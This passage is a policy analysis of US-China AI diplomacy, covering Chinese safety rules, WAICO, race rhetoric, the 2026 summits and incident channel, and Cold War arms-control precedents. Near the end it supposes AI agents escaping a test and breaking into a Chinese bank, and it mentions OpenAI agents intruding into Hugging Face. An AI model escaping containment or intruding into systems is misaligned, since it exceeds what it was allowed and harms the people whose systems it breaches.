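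A government can express this kind of concern without giving anything up. On 27 November a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website called for safety "red lines" and for keeping AI under human control, but it proposed that international cooperation begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Cooperation on these would build some trust, but it would hardly address the danger the journal had described two weeks earlier.

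### Safety rules at home

China's early AI rules mostly concerned politically unacceptable content. According to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026), Concordia AI's annual report finds that attention has moved from what AI systems can say to what they can do, as companies release agents that act for their users. The number of Chinese papers published each month on frontier model safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026.

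The Chinese government has been building institutions too. In 2024 a Party resolution proposed an oversight system for AI security. In February 2025 leading Chinese researchers and policy specialists launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, with official support, as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke take these steps as evidence that China is serious about safety and wants to cooperate.

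Companies have been slower. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments, but Concordia found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release over the past year. Lu describes the government's requirements for the underlying models as modest compared with its rules for applications. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, another consultancy, expects stricter rules and more testing before release.

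Many of these rules would exist even if Beijing had never considered superintelligence, because they also help the Party control information. Beijing's policy on open-weight models would be a better test, because it would lose some influence abroad if it stopped companies from publishing their most dangerous models. Xi again encouraged open source in July, and Schaefer thinks the popularity of free Chinese models gives Beijing a rare opportunity to make other countries depend on Chinese technology.

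Media reports suggest that some restrictions may be coming, but Arcesati can't tell whether officials are worried about safety or about Chinese know-how leaking abroad. Restrictions triggered by a model's skill at hacking or biology would suggest that they are worried about safety, while restrictions on the most commercially valuable models would suggest that they are worried about leakage.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

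China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI organisation at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China* called the offer a soft power play. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the resulting body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) says WAICO aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, with 12 countries from Asia and 10 from Africa, according to the German broadcaster DW.

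The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the organisation and said that a handful of countries or companies could not be allowed to govern AI. Many governments agree. Most countries have no frontier developer, and Johanna Costigan of DigiChina points out that their leaders probably worry more than leaders in Washington about being left out of the AI economy. In his speech Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, joint centres for applying AI, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

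Schaefer sees WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to move poorer countries onto Chinese technology. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found such organisations have had little success, and she wants to see a broader range of members before she believes this one is making progress.

Both accounts can be true, since a good storm warning saves lives even if it also wins customers for Chinese companies. But WAICO shows little about whether China would restrain itself. None of Xi's offers would limit what a Chinese developer may build, and China is the only member with developers near the frontier. The organisation might one day host talks on such limits, but Washington would have to take part. In September Trump told the UN that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’*.

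### What Washington wants

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by saying that the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. Trump has since written, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended building AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project.

The administration often thinks of winning in commercial terms, even though its language suggests a race to superintelligence. Its advisers mainly wanted other countries to adopt American technology, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction". Rendall and colleagues add that a government determined to race would not have kept loosening its chip controls. The administration's aims are harder to interpret because it habitually calls all AI "super intelligence", so a promise to lead in it may refer to technology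 no more advanced than chatbots.

The two governments' stated aims are closer than their language suggests. Each wants its economy to use AI widely and wants other countries to buy its technology. Hass (2026) argues in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* that the idea of a race obscures the differences between the two countries, since private investment drives American AI and state planning drives China's.

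Superintelligence is mainly a goal of American companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the race to AGI is real, but that it is among American companies. This seemed largely right when they wrote it, but it is less certain now that Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu talk about similar goals.

### How companies used the race story

American fears of losing to China took hold in 2017, when Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon began using these fears in their lobbying, and Transformer summarises research by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and Yi-Ling Liu on how they have done so.

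In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators that limits on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI." In its submission on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to argue for more data centres, more government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. Anthropic and Google also wrote about competition with China in their submissions, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

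The idea of an AI arms race is persuasive partly because it makes a company's interests look like the nation's. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, calls this "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies are promoting the country's values and interests. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the arms race is a critical asset for these companies because it wins them government support.

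But companies can profit from a claim that is true, so it is more useful to check the separate claims they make about China.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Chinese developers are serious competitors | Well supported; by most 2026 estimates they were less than a year behind |
| American safety rules would let China overtake | Weak for cheap rules; stronger for a long pause |
| Beijing is running a crash programme to build AGI | No public evidence, though company ambitions are growing |

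As early as 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in government money to compete with it, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official eventually concluded that it was a sales pitch.

The race argument also doesn't support any single policy, since Anthropic uses it to argue for chip controls and Nvidia to argue against them. At least one of them must be wrong about what would help America win, whatever Beijing is trying to do.

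The critics also have connections. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two research groups that it thinks helped shape Biden's chip controls.

### The missile gap

Rendall and colleagues compare the technology lobby to earlier groups that had privileged information and an interest in confrontation, and that exaggerated foreign threats. The most famous American false alarm was the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The US Air Force, which would operate new land-based missiles, gave some of the highest estimates of the Soviet arsenal. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from secret spy flights, which he was unwilling to publish.

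Spy satellites largely settled the question in 1961 by showing that the Soviet Union was behind, but this did not undo the American missile programmes that the mistake had helped to justify.

Claims about Chinese AI are in one respect easier for the public to check than claims about Soviet missiles were, because anyone can download Alibaba's open-weight models and test them. Most people who warn about China today also accept that the United States is ahead. But they may be wrong about Beijing's intentions, which benchmarks and satellite photographs cannot measure directly.

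The later history weakens the case that the race is imaginary, because the missile threat became real. The Soviet Union did not have more long-range missiles than the United States in 1960, but it did by the early 1970s. Historians disagree about how far it was responding to the American build-up.

Rendall and colleagues worry that something similar could happen with AI, and that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting it already is. There is a little direct evidence for this. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a meeting in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards.

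### What a Chinese programme would look like

Rendall and colleagues also note that neither country has yet imposed on AI the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. A Chinese government project to build superintelligence would probably bring such secrecy, and would leave other signs. Each of these signs could have a more innocent cause, and some would appear much sooner than others.

| Possible sign | Another explanation | When outsiders might notice |
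|---|---|---|
| A huge new data centre with its own power supply | Demand from ordinary customers | Many months before it opens |
| The state takes over chips from private companies | Rationing during a shortage | Within weeks, if customers lose access |
| Leading researchers stop publishing or travelling | Fear of spying or poaching | Over several months |
| Companies stop releasing their best models | Profit, or fear of misuse | At the next expected release |

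Some of these signs have already appeared in a mild form. In 2025 Reuters reported that China had told AI leaders to avoid visiting the United States because of security concerns. Schaefer expects training costs to tempt Chinese companies to keep more of their models closed. Several signs together would be much more convincing than any one alone, especially if the government also moved scarce chips away from the factories and online services that AI Plus is supposed to help.

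A project big enough to overtake the United States would be hard to hide, because it would need far more chips than Huawei can make this year and large buildings to house them. Washington might get a year's warning. A smaller effort could escape notice, because a government could borrow enough chips from existing data centres to train one frontier model.

The hardest case to detect would be a Chinese company that built a model able to train its own successor without the government in Beijing having decided to pursue one. If Zhipu did this, it might speed up its research for months before releasing anything that revealed the change. Chinese officials face the same problem with OpenAI and Anthropic, which often use their most capable models internally before anyone outside can test them.

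## What the talks between Washington and Beijing have produced

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024, and their leaders have since made four sets of promises about it. None of the promises is a treaty or limits how capable an AI model either country may build. The most practical is a plan to warn each other about serious AI incidents, though it was unclear at the time of the announcement what would count as a serious incident.

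| Step | What the governments promised | Who would carry it out | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | No agreement | Nobody | Nothing |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Each government, separately | One military use of AI |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | A dialogue between the governments | Left open | Nothing |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | A dialogue, and a channel for AI incidents | Mainly economic officials so far | Nothing |
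| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | Undefined "minimum guardrails"; by the American account, humans in military decisions | Not announced | Possibly some military uses |

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The Geneva talks failed largely because the Americans had sent technical experts and the Chinese had sent diplomats who wanted the chip controls lifted. Tarun Chhabra, one of the American team's leaders, later argued for the controls on Anthropic's behalf. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, a discussion of military AI drifted into politics and trade. They want each country to send both diplomats and technical experts, because diplomats usually can't judge whether a safety test is any good and engineers can't promise that a government will use it.

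Six months later, Biden and Xi declared that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was not a formal agreement, and both governments already wanted the policy. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, think such restraint can still be worth announcing jointly and that the statement could be a model for AI talks.

The benefit is probably small but real. If American generals suspected that China had let AI decide when to launch missiles, they might want to automate their own response, and Xi's statement makes automation a little harder to argue for. A policy that each country follows for its own reasons can also survive a breakdown in talks.

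### The Beijing summit

Official contact on AI then lapsed. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety within hours of taking office in January 2025, and that September one of his advisers told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in South Korea in October 2025 but set up nothing for AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026).

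MacCarthy and Schonander date the change to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. The company's programme letting other organisations use the model to repair their software grew to 150 members in 15 countries. None of the members were Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese officials already had Mythos to worry about, and American officials could expect Chinese companies to build something similar before long.

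Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Afterwards Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. A dialogue requires only that officials meet, whereas the protocol Bessent described would presumably require each government to do something about its own companies.

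The two governments also described the rest of the summit differently. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, notes that both claimed to have made relations more stable but meant different things by it, with Washington advertising a set of deals and Beijing a doctrine.

Before the summit, Singer had suggested that the two governments start with safety testing. They could compare how they organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave before its release. Under his proposal, they would withhold some information, including prompts that get a model to reveal sensitive data and specialist biology that would make it more dangerous. The subject is narrow enough for rivals to discuss, and the exchange would be useful even if they agreed on nothing else.

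Four months passed before the officials met. In July, China's foreign ministry said it was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators were more suspicious, believing that Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was getting ahead, and that the US would tighten its controls anyway.

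### The September dialogue and the incident channel

The dialogue began as an item in trade talks. On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. The official Chinese report, published by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers the economic discussions and mentions the AI talks in one sentence. China's commerce ministry nevertheless called this the countries' first AI dialogue, although they had already held AI talks in Geneva. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent said he had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security.

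Economic officials have some advantages in these talks. Bessent and He meet often and have their leaders' confidence, which the Geneva delegations may have lacked. But they also have tariffs, soybeans and rare earths to settle, and neither is an expert on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander had warned in July against sending politicians without specialists.

Trump and Xi approved the plan at their Washington summit that week. The two governments published nearly identical sentences about it, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces.

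| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

The White House also said the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese text, published a day later, still called it AI. The difference is harmless in itself, but it is an early example of Washington announcing an agreement that Beijing did not visibly keep.

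Neither text includes Bessent's idea from May of a protocol against non-state actors. The Chinese accounts of the talks come closest. Xi proposed that the two countries "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi later said the leaders had agreed to do so, according to The New Indian Express's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

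The two sides also disagreed in public about how much they wanted from the talks. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he would discuss super intelligence with Xi but wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. Wang's remarks a month later suggest that it did not. He called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump had told the UN two days before the summit that he rejected anything of the kind.

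At the same summit, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, though the Chinese statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This separate promise could matter as much for AI accidents, because commanders might not have time to wait for a message from the Treasury if an accident hit a military network.

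### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

On 10 November, before the next meeting, Bessent told an audience in New York that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also wanted no illusions about the two countries' differences.

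Six days later the Commerce Department announced the remote-access rule. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Roytburg had described looser chip controls as one of Xi's main requests in September. Chinese diplomats had wanted the same thing in Geneva, and Washington was still refusing.

After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" on superintelligence. He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it. A very low minimum would be consistent with both remarks, but neither government has to do anything until someone defines that minimum.

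Bessent described a more definite agreement on CNBC the next day, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports three versions of it. He first said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and finally that no major operation should begin without a human involved.

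The first version would cover a drone choosing its target or a defence system firing at an incoming missile. The last might cover neither, since a general could order an attack and leave AI to choose every target. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used about nuclear weapons. Someone with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but may not have much control over it.

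The Chinese account does not mention military decisions or guardrails. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. That could include military AI, and such summaries often leave things out, so Bessent may well be right about what the leaders said. But if China later gave AI more control over its weapons, Washington would have little to cite except Bessent's interview. In 2024, by contrast, both leaders affirmed the nuclear statement.

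Xinhua and Bessent also did not make clear whether officials had held the exchange on testing that Bessent expected, or when the incident channel would open. The dialogue's November round may have taken place quietly or consisted only of the leaders' own conversation.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. According to AsiaOne, they will probably have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and the future of their trade truce, which BigGo Finance says runs out in January. The leaders agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for stable relations. That plan would be an obvious place to define the guardrails, but Xinhua's report does not connect it with AI. With so much trade business unsettled, AI could easily get only a single sentence again.

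### Theatre or a first step

No agreement between the two governments is known to have delayed an AI model. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), thinks both want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so highly for competition that it is "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies should keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If the talks are meant to slow the race, it is fair to call them theatre. They could even do some harm, because both leaders can cite them when asked what they are doing about the danger.

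The other reading is that rivals start with warnings, as Washington and Moscow did with their hotline in 1963, because warnings require little of either side. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make relations less dependent on the two leaders. American specialists at a Brookings event in October also wanted to start small. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, did not think arms control was a suitable framework yet, because the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

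By that standard, the talks have done better than some people expected. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought it too ambitious to hope that the next round would produce what Paul Triolo had proposed, a crisis mechanism with agreed limits on activities such as AI-enabled hacking and model theft. By September the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for incidents, but they had not agreed on the limits.

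People who hold these two views mostly agree about what has happened so far but disagree about what will follow. The warning channel doesn't commit either government to negotiate limits. It could prevent a war even if it never leads to limits, so it makes sense to judge it by whether it would work as a warning channel.

If AI agents built by an American company escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, the company would probably find out first and would have to tell Washington. Officials there would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether to admit to Beijing that an American system was responsible. An honest warning might reveal how the agents got in and what else they could do. For the warning to help, Chinese officials would have to believe it, even though a government that had ordered the attack might send the same message.

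Diplomats could make much of this easier by listing in advance the incidents that require a warning, naming the offices that send and receive it, and practising the procedure. Kyle Chan of Brookings would begin with "selective sharing", in which each government discusses a few incidents, including ones that are already public. The OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face would be a good first case, because discussing it would give away few secrets and would show whether officials in the two countries judge the event in the same way.

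The companies say they want such reporting too. On 23 September Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that governments needed fast, shared reports of AI incidents. Amodei proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then adding ways to verify them and finally a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with the alerts, which are much easier to agree on than verification. The first good evidence that the channel works would be one government reporting an embarrassing accident that the other would not otherwise have discovered.

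The talks have also continued despite November's chip rule, although China gave up nothing by taking part. China might react differently if Washington asked for a limit on Chinese models.

### Unofficial talks and joint research

Scholars and scientists kept meeting while their governments did not. The longest-running of these dialogues on AI, between Brookings and Tsinghua University, began in October 2019. It has brought together nearly 40 experts over twelve rounds and continued through the pandemic and two changes of American president. Two private foundations pay for it, so neither government can end it by cutting a budget. In China Focus, Yaqi Li contrasts this with cooperation on climate change, which depended on political leaders and shrank when Trump withdrew his support.

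These meetings have produced some useful work. In 2024, the Brookings and Tsinghua group published a glossary of American and Chinese definitions of AI terms used in national security, which it updated in January 2026. In 2025, 88 researchers from 11 countries, including China, signed the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research. The Carnegie Endowment and Concordia AI have written together about AI safety. In March 2026, the American organisers of the IDAIS meetings and scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai compared the two countries' rules for frontier AI.

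Li thinks this cooperation has lasted because the technical risks are shared, many of the researchers know one another, and no established international body assesses those risks for governments. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI, which Bengio has co-chaired, so the last reason may become less important.

The research has had little visible effect on policy. Li says that in Washington the people who attend these dialogues rarely mix with the security specialists who brief Congress. Chinese participants are often closer to their government, which makes it easier for them to be heard but harder for foreigners to know whether they are giving their own opinions. Chan thinks official talks matter even if they achieve little at first, because Chinese experts need a signal from their leaders that they are allowed to engage.

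Li expected that there might be no official framework for AI cooperation while Trump was president, but the two governments agreed on one in September. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, they returned to talks because of Claude Mythos, not because of the scholars. The scholars have still done some of the work that officials now need, and Li suggests connecting them with the bodies that write technical standards in each country. The glossary could help sooner, because the two governments have promised to report incidents involving a technology for which they do not yet use the same name.

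## What Cold War arms control did and did not achieve

People on every side of the AI debate use the Cold War as evidence. Aschenbrenner says the superpowers could cut their arsenals only because each had thousands of warheads to spare. Supporters of the new incident channel compare it to the 1963 hotline, and people who would bargain from a lead can cite the missiles NATO sent to Europe in the 1980s. Washington and Moscow reached some agreements that lasted for decades. But they failed to agree in 1946, when there were hardly any nuclear weapons to give up, and in 1972 they signed a treaty that the Soviet government soon broke on an enormous scale.

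### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it had fewer than 20. A State Department committee advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed handing the technology to a new UN authority, which would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. The committee did not think inspectors could police plants run by national governments. But if only the authority could lawfully run such plants, any country found running one would plainly be breaking the rules.

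President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. In his speech to the UN on 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded that violators face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no country could veto. He warned that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working.

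Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order and insisted on keeping the veto. Governments would ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, and would consider how to enforce the ban only after it was in force, according to OSTI's *international control*. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, called this "thoroughly disingenuous" in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* and said it hid the basic issue of inspection. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

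Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) studies these negotiations for lessons about AI. It points out that Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, so Washington could have learned what it wanted and then pulled out. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint at the time. He said the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its progress and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

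A fairer order of steps would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. For example, inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed which Soviet sites to bomb.

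People who want to keep China behind can cite the Baruch Plan as a real example of a dictator who negotiated for propaganda while his scientists built the weapon. But the same history suggests that a lead may not last long. Washington tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, much as it now tries to control advanced chips. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought Soviet ore was too poor and Soviet industry too backward for a quick success. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested a bomb in August 1949, which surprised most of American intelligence. Uranium also turned out to be more common than people had thought, as Summerscales (2026) notes in *The Race to Nonproliferation*. Advanced chips are much harder to make than uranium is to find, so chip controls may work for longer.

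Even with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, the United States did not get the Soviet Union to agree to international control, which is a difficulty for those who would bargain from a lead in AI. Baruch's offer let the United States keep its bombs until the last stage, and Moscow saw it as a way to make the American advantage permanent. A much more modest version survived in the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which inspects nuclear plants but doesn't own them.

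### The hotline and the test ban, 1963

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, which did not require either side to give up weapons or accept inspections.

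The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and President Johnson sent aircraft towards it. He used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to investigate, not to join the war. This is close to what Xiao Qian wants from a channel for AI accidents. But while Soviet forces in the area could watch where the aircraft went, Chinese officials might have no quick way to check an American explanation of a cyberattack.

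In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain also signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kennedy had helped the negotiations in June by announcing that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. Each country could detect such tests from far away, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Underground tests were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. Kennedy wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and Khrushchev would accept only two or three, so the treaty did not cover underground tests.

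Testing then moved underground. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out about two-thirds of its nuclear tests after 1963. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had frightened people in both countries, but it did little to slow the development of new weapons.

These agreements are a good precedent for people who want to start with shared dangers. They also show that unequal rivals can reach agreement, since the United States had roughly 28,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 and the Soviet Union about 4,000. But the test ban treaty required little of either country, because both could go on testing underground. China, which had not yet built a bomb, denounced the treaty as an attempt by the nuclear powers to protect their monopoly, and tested its first weapon in October 1964. If Washington and Beijing agreed to keep powerful AI models away from everyone else, other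 governments might make the same complaint.

### SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, but the Americans had more warheads. In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements negotiated in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). An interim agreement, known as SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors at each, and a later protocol cut this to one site.

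The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to check compliance with SALT I, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide the weapons being monitored. Each side could count the other's missile silos and submarines from satellite images, but not the warheads inside each missile, and SALT I did not limit warheads.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
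| Land-based launchers under SALT I | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Long-range warheads, 1972 | about 5,700 | about 2,500 |
| Long-range warheads, 1980 | about 9,200 | about 6,000 |

The number of warheads grew because engineers had learned to put several on one missile and aim each at a different target. The Americans began deploying such missiles in 1970, before the Soviet Union had tested one. During the talks, each government proposed a ban that the other was bound to refuse. The American proposal required inspectors on Soviet soil, while the Soviet proposal allowed testing, which would have let Soviet engineers catch up. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's chief negotiator, later said he wished he had thought harder about what a world of such missiles would be like. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began putting multiple warheads on its own missiles, which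 were larger and could carry more.

The United States left the technology in which it was ahead out of the agreement and lost much of its advantage within a decade, which is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants to keep a lead. It might have done better to trade the lead away while it was still valuable, as supporters of bargaining recommend doing with chips now. But a ban might not have been possible, because Moscow was refusing inspectors.

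The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences for 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. It rested on the idea that if one country built defences, the other would build more missiles to get through them, so both would be safer and richer without the defences. The Soviet Union broke the treaty at least once. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials denied the breach until 1989 and then agreed to demolish the radar. Washington could safely wait those six years because one radar could not win a war. It would have less time to respond if the breach were an AI model that might give China a decisive advantage within months.

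*Cold War to Code War*, a paper by ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, says the SALT agreements prepared the way for later treaties that made real cuts. That is fair, but the first of those treaties came 15 years after SALT I. In between, the two arsenals grew by thousands of warheads, and the US Senate did not approve a second SALT treaty after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan.

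### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned countries from developing, making or storing biological weapons, but had no system of inspection. It isn't clear which country was ahead at the time. The United States had run a large programme, but Nixon ended it in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. He thought nuclear weapons were enough to deter an attack, and that biological weapons might mainly help poorer countries.

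The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

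This case supports Aschenbrenner's argument more than any other. The Soviet government broke its promise for nearly 20 years in laboratories that could pass for civilian ones, and the United States could not prove it. American restraint did not inspire Soviet restraint either, since some Soviet officials apparently assumed that Nixon's announcement was a trick.

Soviet cheating hurt the United States less than one might expect, because the United States had given up its biological weapons believing it didn't need them, and nuclear deterrence still protected it. A country can therefore accept an unverified promise if it would be safe even after the other side broke it. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons might meet that condition, but a pause in AI development would not if a few months' lead could decide who dominates.

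### NATO's missiles and the INF Treaty

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe. NATO had nothing comparable on land. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles starting in 1983, while offering to negotiate limits on both American and Soviet missiles. President Reagan later proposed that both countries eliminate these missiles entirely.

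The pressure took years to work. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out. Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader on 11 March 1985, and talks resumed the next day. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

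The inspections went far beyond anything Moscow had accepted before. Inspectors counted the missiles at bases and watched soldiers destroy them. They could visit at short notice for 13 years, and they lived beside one missile factory in each country to check what left it. A complete ban made their work easier, because a single banned missile proved a violation and nobody had to keep an exact count.

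People who favor bargaining from a lead have good reason to cite this example, because NATO threatened to deploy missiles the Soviet Union feared and offered to stop if Moscow gave up its own. But NATO had no lead in these missiles, and it did not ask Moscow to accept second place. Reagan offered the same limit for both sides, which Goldstein and Salib think an AI deal would also need. An American offer that kept China permanently behind would look more like the Baruch Plan.

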